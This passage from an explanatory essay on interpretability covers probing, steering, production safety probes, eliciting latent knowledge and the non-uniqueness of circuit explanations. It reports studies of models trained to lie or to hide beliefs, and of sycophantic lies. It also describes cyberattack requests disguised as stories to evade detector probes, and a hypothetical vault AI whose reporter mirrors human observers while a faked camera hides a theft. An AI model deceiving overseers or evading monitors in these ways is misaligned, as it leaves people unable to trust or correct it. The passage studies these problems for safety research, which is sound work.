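| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

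A probe could easily find where phrases begin, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property lowered BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the end. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did lower its accuracy, but only by about one point.

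The sizes of the larger effects are less reliable. For syntactic relations, the method removed 738 of the 768 directions, leaving little information of any kind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. They then tried two newer methods that remove only one direction per label. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 87% with one method and 90% with the other, while removing random directions had almost no effect. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the original drop to 62% implied.

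A removal test can rule out that the network's predictions depend on linearly readable information about a property at a given layer. It does not trace the steps by which the network uses that information, which is the aim of circuits research, or show what would happen if we strengthened the property instead of deleting it.

### A two-dimensional example

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its output. Adding the probe's own direction, the obvious choice, can fail even when the probe is very accurate.

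A hypothetical network represents each film review with two numbers, $x$ and $y$. On average, $x$ is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, while $y$ is 0 for both. Within each group, both numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both rise with the review's length.

On its own, $y$ says nothing about whether a review is favourable. But it helps us interpret $x$, because a high $y$ suggests that $x$ is high only because the review is long. The most accurate linear probe therefore subtracts most of $y$ from $x$. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the two groups and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group, the best direction for reading is

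$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

which here is proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. A simpler choice is the difference in means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which points along $(1, 0)$.

Suppose the network's score for the word "good" equals $x + y$. Moving along the probe's direction raises $x$ and lowers $y$ by almost as much, so the score barely changes. In another network with the same activations, the score might equal $x - y$. The table shows how a step of length 1 changes the score in each network.

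| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Change if the score is $x+y$ | Change if the score is $x-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -0.9)$, the best probe | 98.9% | 0.07 | 1.41 |
| $(1, 0)$, the difference in means | 84.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 69.6% | 1.41 | 0 |

The best direction for steering is the worst of the three probes in the first network, but it is close to the best probe in the second. Someone who has only the activations and labels cannot tell which network they have, because both networks could have produced the same data. They could find out by adding a vector to the activations and observing the output.

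### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) work out what determines the effect of a push in a real language model. Their measure of how strongly the model expresses a concept is the total probability it gives to the concept's tokens. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't".

Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $\mathbf{r}_c$ be a list with a 1 for each token that belongs to concept $c$ and a 0 for every other token. The matrix $J_h$ records how much each token's score changes when the activation $h$ moves slightly. Adding a small vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes the scores by about $J_h\mathbf{v}$. The softmax rule then raises a token's probability if its score rises by more than the average, and lowers it otherwise. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives the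 covariance between $\mathbf{r}_c$ and $J_h\mathbf{v}$, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so the concept's total probability changes by about

$$\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J_h\mathbf{v}) \times \sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}_c) \times \mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}_c,\, J_h\mathbf{v}).$$

Shafran and Geva call $\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J_h\mathbf{v})$ the capacity. It measures how much the push changes the output, whether or not the change relates to the concept. The best probe in the film example has very low capacity when the score is $x+y$.

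The responsiveness, $\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}_c)$, depends on the context and not on the push. It equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens. The responsiveness is 0.5 when $P$ is 50%, about 0.1 when $P$ is 1%, and 0.01 when $P$ is 0.01%. A small push therefore has little effect on words that would make no sense at that point in the text.

The alignment, $\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}_c, J_h\mathbf{v})$, is high if the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens more than the scores of other tokens. If the alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

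Shafran and Geva tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, GPT-4.1 mini completed 304 openings like "The main takeaway is" in a way that expressed the concept. It also wrote a neutral completion of each opening. They used 243 openings to fit a linear probe and a difference in means for each concept at five depths in each model, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

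Only a few directions had much capacity. In a typical context, the model's sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions, and probe directions had 38% more than random ones.

The effect of steering depended just as much on context. As long as the text stayed fluent, nearly 95% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. The best direction for promoting a concept in one context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment in another, and less in early layers. When capacity was in its bottom quarter and responsiveness and alignment were in their top quarters, the effect fell by 84%. In the equivalent comparisons for the other two factors, low responsiveness cut the effect by 95% and low alignment could reverse it.

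The effect of a push can depend heavily on where we apply it. For example, suppose the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and we want the model to answer "green". Pushing along the direction for green at the final word has high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. Pushing at the earlier word "green" has an alignment of 0.88, and its estimated effect on the answer is 3.2 times as large.

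Shafran and Geva then trained what they call causal probes, which can use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. In the film example, this is like not letting the probe subtract $y$. The typical steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

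A probe can be heavily constrained and lose little accuracy, so accuracy is a poor way to choose between directions for steering. The causal probes' gains look less impressive beside the difference in means, which often steered about as well and is simpler to compute. The measure of success also suits concepts that show up in particular words, and would be harder to apply to something like flattery, which a model can express in almost any words.

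### The best separator steers worst

A chatbot often receives one instruction from the company that deploys it and a conflicting one from the user. The company might ask for answers in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collected 41 such conflicts whose outcome a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B followed the company's instruction only 10% of the time.

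A linear probe could predict which side would win with 97% accuracy from the activations just before the model began its answer. A classifier given only which conflict the prompt contained and how each side had phrased its instruction was right 80% of the time. That is the right baseline, rather than the 50% expected by chance, so the activations added 17 percentage points.

The researchers then steered the model towards the company's side on four of the conflicts. They counted only coherent answers, because in one setting 98% of the outputs were repetitive loops that the checking program could still mark as obedient. Without steering, the model followed the company in 13.2% of coherent answers. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, calculated with the same $\Sigma^{-1}$ formula as the best probe in the film example, raised this to only 15.6%. Steering along the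 average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

None of the four probes could do this alone. At a strength where their average reached 39.5%, the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may have kept what the conflicts had in common and cancelled what was specific to each, though the experiment does not test this. The average still failed in two of the eight cases, including the one where the company asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text. The steering results come from one model and from conflicts about format and wording, so they may not carry over to conflicts about safety.

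The difference in means is not a dependable alternative either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about places and events that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The difference in means between real and invented subjects separated the two perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A different direction, built from words that typically begin a refusal, affected refusals but was a mediocre detector of invented subjects.

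Sometimes a direction that a probe can read also affects the model's output. In the same Gemma model, a single direction could be used both to predict whether the model would wrap its JSON in formatting marks and to stop it from doing so. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found directions that distinguish languages in seven models and used them to switch the output language. In one test on a small Qwen model, a push along such a direction made 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 3% for a random push of the same size.

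Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction did not predict which behaviours are easy to control, although they had hoped it would. When they built the two directions independently, the directions were close to perpendicular for both formatting and invented answers. The two behaviours differed in how well the steering direction could detect them. It detected formatting almost perfectly, but invented answers only moderately well.

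### A detector needs less

A probe can still be used as an alarm, because an alarm, like the decision to carry an umbrella, requires only a forecast. A company that wants to find malicious requests needs the probe's score to correlate with malice in the messages it receives, whether or not the network uses the probe's direction or pushing along it would have any effect. In the film example, the $(1, -0.9)$ probe is right about 98.9% of reviews in both networks, so the data are enough to show that it works as an alarm, but not to show what steering with it would do.

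Probes also need little extra compute, because the network computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of these probes made about as few errors as a separate language model checking the same prompts, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Google has deployed probes of this kind.

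When attacks are rare, even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million messages are malicious, and a probe catches 97% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 97 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also had a language model check prompts whose probe scores were neither clearly high nor clearly low. Checking 8% of the prompts this way gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

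### Detecting things in new kinds of data

A detector needs a correlation that still holds where the company uses it. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data cannot establish this, and several recent studies have found large drops in accuracy on data from other sources.

Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts. It averages its score over every token, and it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where pages of harmless code dilute the signal. Another design, also trained only on short prompts, looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens and missed only 3% of the long attacks. The activations had therefore contained the evidence, but averaging had hidden it. One variant that looks for peaks caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

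Much smaller changes can also make a probe less accurate. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on 29 public datasets to detect malicious messages. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 97.4% of them. Adding an average of three typos per message, mostly near the end, cut this to 85.4% without changing the messages' meaning. A typo's effect fades within about ten tokens, but the probe read the activations at the end of the message, close to the typos. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training on messages with typos helped less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points.

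Leaving a whole dataset out of training exposed a larger problem. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random malicious message higher than a random harmless one. On the missing dataset, it fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, even without any added typos.

A probe's score can drop like this even when the activations still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Existing probes did badly on new tasks, but probes trained on those tasks did well, so the activations still contained the information in a different arrangement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a lower score could mean either that the network represents the property less well or that the inputs reveal less about it.

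Some probes still work after the data or the model changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model had mixed up which facts belonged to whom. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information changed. When two of these changed together, it did better in five of the six. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for unsafe prompts can also work on later versions of a model, even though further training has rotated the direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

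Changing how the activations are represented can also improve a probe. One approach replaces each activation's raw numbers with measures of how it relates to a fixed set of reference examples. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), this raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.75 for probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. It made almost no difference on average for probes that detect harmful content.

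These results suggest testing a detector on labelled examples from the setting where it will run, and repeating the test when the inputs change. Otherwise a failure may go unnoticed, because a detector that misses every case gives the same output as one that has no cases to detect. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, built a detector to trigger corrections in a very small language model. On new data, it fired on about 7% of the ordinary answers and on none of the 2,400 that needed correcting.

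Attackers can also change the traffic on purpose. Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise cyberattack requests as parts of a story. The probe they had selected for overall performance missed 9% of ordinary short attacks and 42% of the disguised ones. A language model used as the detector, which costs more to run, still missed 21% of the disguised attacks.

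## What a model believes and what a person would say

The last section covered detectors for things people can check, such as whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack. Developers also want to know whether a model's answer is true when nobody can check it. They can train a probe only on questions people can answer, and then have to trust it on the rest.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. The plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake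 picture.

To predict the fake picture, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

At least two reporters would reproduce these answers perfectly. A direct translator states in words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the predicted footage and the plan.

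| Is the diamond still in the room? | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft hidden by a fake picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

Training includes only the first two kinds of scene, so the developers could not learn which reporter they have from more training data or a held-out test of the same kind. If the people labelling the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it reproduces the mistake.

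### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for one conceivable case in which it fails. Finding such a case shows that the remedy isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. The operator knows what really happened, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gets some answers wrong. But a better simulator could pass this test. Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. A reporter that checks the footage and the plan for all hundred will catch anything the operator tries, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

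AI assistants could teach people that physics, which would let the operator label more cases. The counterexample is that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, the predictor will use facts that people could learn only with more computing power than the developers have.

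The developers could also leave the data unchanged and penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. But that mapping gets more complicated as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the room atom by atom, even "diamond" may need a very long definition, while the model of a person stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the penalty favours the simulator.

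Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalties on computing time and on inconsistent answers across similar scenes, though they found possible ways around both. In the report, Christiano puts the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

The newer *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. This relies on the model extrapolating beyond the best evaluator in its training, and it could just as well learn to say what a very careful person would say.

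### Truth and popular opinion

Suppose a developer trains a probe on 1,000 statements. For 950 of them, the truth matches what most people would say. In a second set, the two match for only 60% of statements. The table shows how a probe that perfectly reads the truth would score, and how one that perfectly reads what most people would say would score.

| What the probe reads | First set, correct labels | Second set, correct labels | First set, labelled by popular opinion |
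|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| What most people would say | 95% | 60% | 100% |

Real probes make errors, so a developer who saw 95% accuracy on held-out statements from the first set would probably be satisfied. Only the 50 statements on which most people are wrong can show whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion, because the probe for truth gets all of them right and the probe for popular opinion gets all of them wrong. If the labels come from ordinary raters, these 50 statements lower the score of the probe for truth.

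The developer could ask experts to label many more common misconceptions. That would separate truth from popular opinion, but not from expert opinion, which would always match the labels because experts supplied them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a usable dataset has to consist of settled facts, and that on such facts truth coincides with properties like "accepted by the scientific community" and "true and easy to verify online". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its truth probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, since language models learn from human-written text.

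To separate truth from expert opinion, we need cases where the experts are wrong and we know it. We can create such cases by hiding a fact from the experts, as the vault's operator does, or by asking for forecasts and waiting for the outcome. But where human judgement is unreliable and no outcome reveals the error, we have no correct label to give.

### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and wrote each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the network's activations for both versions and subtracted from each the average for its answer, so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last.

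The probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Exactly one version is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimises the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5, which would be consistent but useless. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

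Across five models, this method, called contrast-consistent search, answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When wrong answers earlier in the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, contrast-consistent search stayed accurate. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a network would satisfy the same consistency conditions.

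Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions. For example, if $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Reversing all the answers also leaves the loss at zero, so the method cannot determine which group of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

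Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe would find such a feature in a real network, which the proof does not show. They used film reviews that a probe should sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, including some trained by contrast-consistent search, had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

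In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice about the film, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers about a new company, though the prompt did not include her view of it. Simpler methods that grouped the activations mostly did not do this.

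These probes may not have been detecting Alice's beliefs as such. In the film test, the probe was not responding to the review itself, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it could have got the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

More consistency conditions might rule out features like "Banana", but people's beliefs are also roughly consistent, so a feature that tracks some person's beliefs could pass too. Burns suggested that a network would contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

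### Current probes for truth and lies

Most recent probes are trained with labels, and sometimes they work well even when the model's output is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still recover the correct answer, especially from the middle layers. However, it is hard to know what a probe has learned to detect.

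Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game with the same structure as the vault. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a language model earns rewards for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. After training, a Gemma model lied to rivals in every test. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC averaged 0.006. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

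With allies, the secret bit is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer would have identical labels. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe for the expected answer will score near 0 as a truth detector. A score near 0 therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information had not disappeared. However, that probe also had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt stated the bit, it may have been reading a stored copy.

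In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model instructed to lie to rivals. Both were right about every held-out conversation with an ally. On the same conversations with a rival instead, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Role-play causes similar confusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes from earlier work could detect false answers from models told to act as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most could when the true answers used for comparison came from an ordinary assistant. The researchers then put the same character's prompt before both the true and the false answers, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt.

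They also tested whether probes distinguish truthfulness from instruction-following. A prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives the AUC of four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
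| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including cases where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The researchers made the last probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. But there are probably other confusions that nobody has tested for. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but its AUC with the characters was 0.171.

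Varied training data helped in another study. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on ordinary true and false statements failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on every kind of truth and lying in the study did well on all of them. This approach works only for the kinds of lie that researchers have thought to include in the training data.

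Realistic lies are also hard to obtain. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. One assumes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

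The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. On models that had only been told to lie, median scores for two kinds of probe and a classifier based on follow-up questions were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the lie.

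This selection is hard to avoid. To test a lie detector, we need to know what the model believes, and finding that out is a form of lie detection. The test therefore uses lies that researchers can detect in some other way, and they may not be able to detect the most worrying lies.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour, which requires only a rough correlation with lying. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Given the results, the weak hope is plausible, but the strong one is far from being realised. It requires a probe that detects the model's belief rather than something that usually accompanies it, so we also need to say what a belief in a network would be.

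### What would count as a belief?

Training a model to say that the sky is green may teach it to lie, but it may instead make the model believe the claim or produce the words as a reflex. Only the first case is a lie, if lying means saying something one believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a lie detector failed on these models, the reason may be that they weren't lying.

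Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition is easy to apply and suits a test in which a character contradicts the assistant. It would not help with the vault, because the ordinary answer there may come from a human simulator.

Some people argue that a language model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards it for predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected us for reproduction, yet we still track what is true at least some of the time. They propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

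The first is accuracy on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. Donald Davidson similarly argued that to interpret a stranger's language, we have to assume that most of their beliefs about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, are true. This assumption comes from outside the data, like the assumptions needed to tell a smoker's wishes from their mistakes.

The second requirement is coherence. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. One early probe failed this test when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, and its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The third requirement is uniformity, meaning the same method of reading beliefs should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. The last is use, meaning the model relies on the state to produce its output.

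A state that tracks what a well-informed person would believe could meet the first three requirements. It would be accurate on any facts we can check, roughly coherent, and available for every subject. It could also meet the fourth, because using it would help a model predict human writing.

A network may also contain both kinds of state. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a truth probe with a probe that separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from those they did not. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the model represents "people then believed this" separately from "this is true". According to the paper, however, the truth probe may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is.

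We can still distinguish the two states by what the model uses each one for. Suppose the vault's predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale under the diamond. If a researcher alters the state that represents the diamond's presence, this forecast should change, even when the camera shows a fake picture. Altering the state that represents an observer's opinion should change only the prediction of what the observer will say. To run this test, the researcher would first have to find the right parts of the network to alter.

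## Whether a causal explanation of a network is unique

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what steps those parts carry out. Their explanations combine an algorithm with a map of where in the network each step happens. The neurons and connections on the map are called a circuit. Researchers can test an explanation by altering the circuit and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Passing this test is stronger evidence for an explanation than a probe's accuracy, but a rival explanation might also pass.

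### Swapping one step of a computation

Suppose a small network takes two pairs of coins as input. It outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. This is a version of a task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). We suspect the network sets $P$ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, sets $Q$ in the same way for the second pair, and outputs "yes" if $P = Q$.

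Getting all 16 possible inputs right would not confirm this. The correct answer is "yes" whenever the number of heads is even, so the network could instead be counting heads, or comparing coin 1 with coin 3 and coin 2 with coin 4.

An interchange intervention tests the suspected steps directly. We first run the network on heads–heads, heads–tails, where $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$, and then on heads–tails, tails–tails, where $P = 0$ and $Q = 1$. It answers "no" both times. We then repeat the first run, but overwrite the activations that we think store $P$ with their values from the second run. If we are right, the network now has $P = 0$ and $Q = 0$ and will answer "yes".

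Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of activation swaps between inputs for which the network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some map from activations to the algorithm's variables makes the two agree under every intervention. They agree if changing the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

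### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A network may contain more than one working circuit. Suppose our network also compares coin 1 with coin 3 and coin 2 with coin 4, and answers "yes" if either method does. If we keep either method and delete everything else, the network still gets all 16 inputs right, so each circuit looks like a complete explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that intervening on single components resolves this kind of ambiguity. Deleting only one method from our network changes no answers, which shows that something else can do the same job.

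In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

One strategy was to find a circuit and then interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could implement it.

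| Search | Test | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone gives every correct answer | 85 circuits |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Each neuron's activations consistently match a logic gate | About 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all |
| Locations for two chosen algorithms | Every interchange intervention gives the predicted answer | 159 locations, including some for each algorithm |

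Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for one algorithm. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

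These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons they assign to the same algorithm. But two different algorithms also passed every interchange intervention in the same network, so the tests did not determine which algorithm the network uses. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

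### Do language models have this problem?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

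Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no indispensable components, but their own results suggest a qualification. When everything else was deleted, three of the shared connections still gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy above 99%, but deleting any two cut it to about 31%. The researchers found good circuits without these three connections only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

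The result also depends on what researchers put in place of the activations they remove. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Those activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons probably supplied something the model needs for every country, rather than storing facts about the capital as the first test alone might suggest.

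Yavuz then asked three other small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about who the main character is could change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had only weakly preferred the correct answer.

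### When any algorithm fits any network

Networks often spread one variable across many neurons, so researchers transform the activations into new coordinates, swap the value of one coordinate, and transform back. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

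A second coin network shows how this can happen. It has two hidden neurons. $D$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and $E$ is 1 if the final answer is "yes". The output copies $E$ and isn't connected to $D$, so swapping $D$ doesn't change the output, and our algorithm fails the ordinary test.

Now let $P = D$, and let $Q$ be 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. This gives the right values of $P$ and $Q$ for every input. For heads–heads, heads–tails, $D = 1$ and $E = 0$, so $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$. We change $P$ to 0 and translate back. $D$ is now 0, and $E$ has to be 1 because $P$ and $Q$ are equal, so the network answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The same happens for every other swap, so the algorithm passes perfectly. It passes because the translation compares $P$ with $Q$ and writes the result into $E$, even though the network never compares them.

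Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. On a version of the coin task with numbers in place of coins, flexible non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in an untrained network with random weights. On a version of the "John and Mary" task, they reached 100% in untrained language models. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

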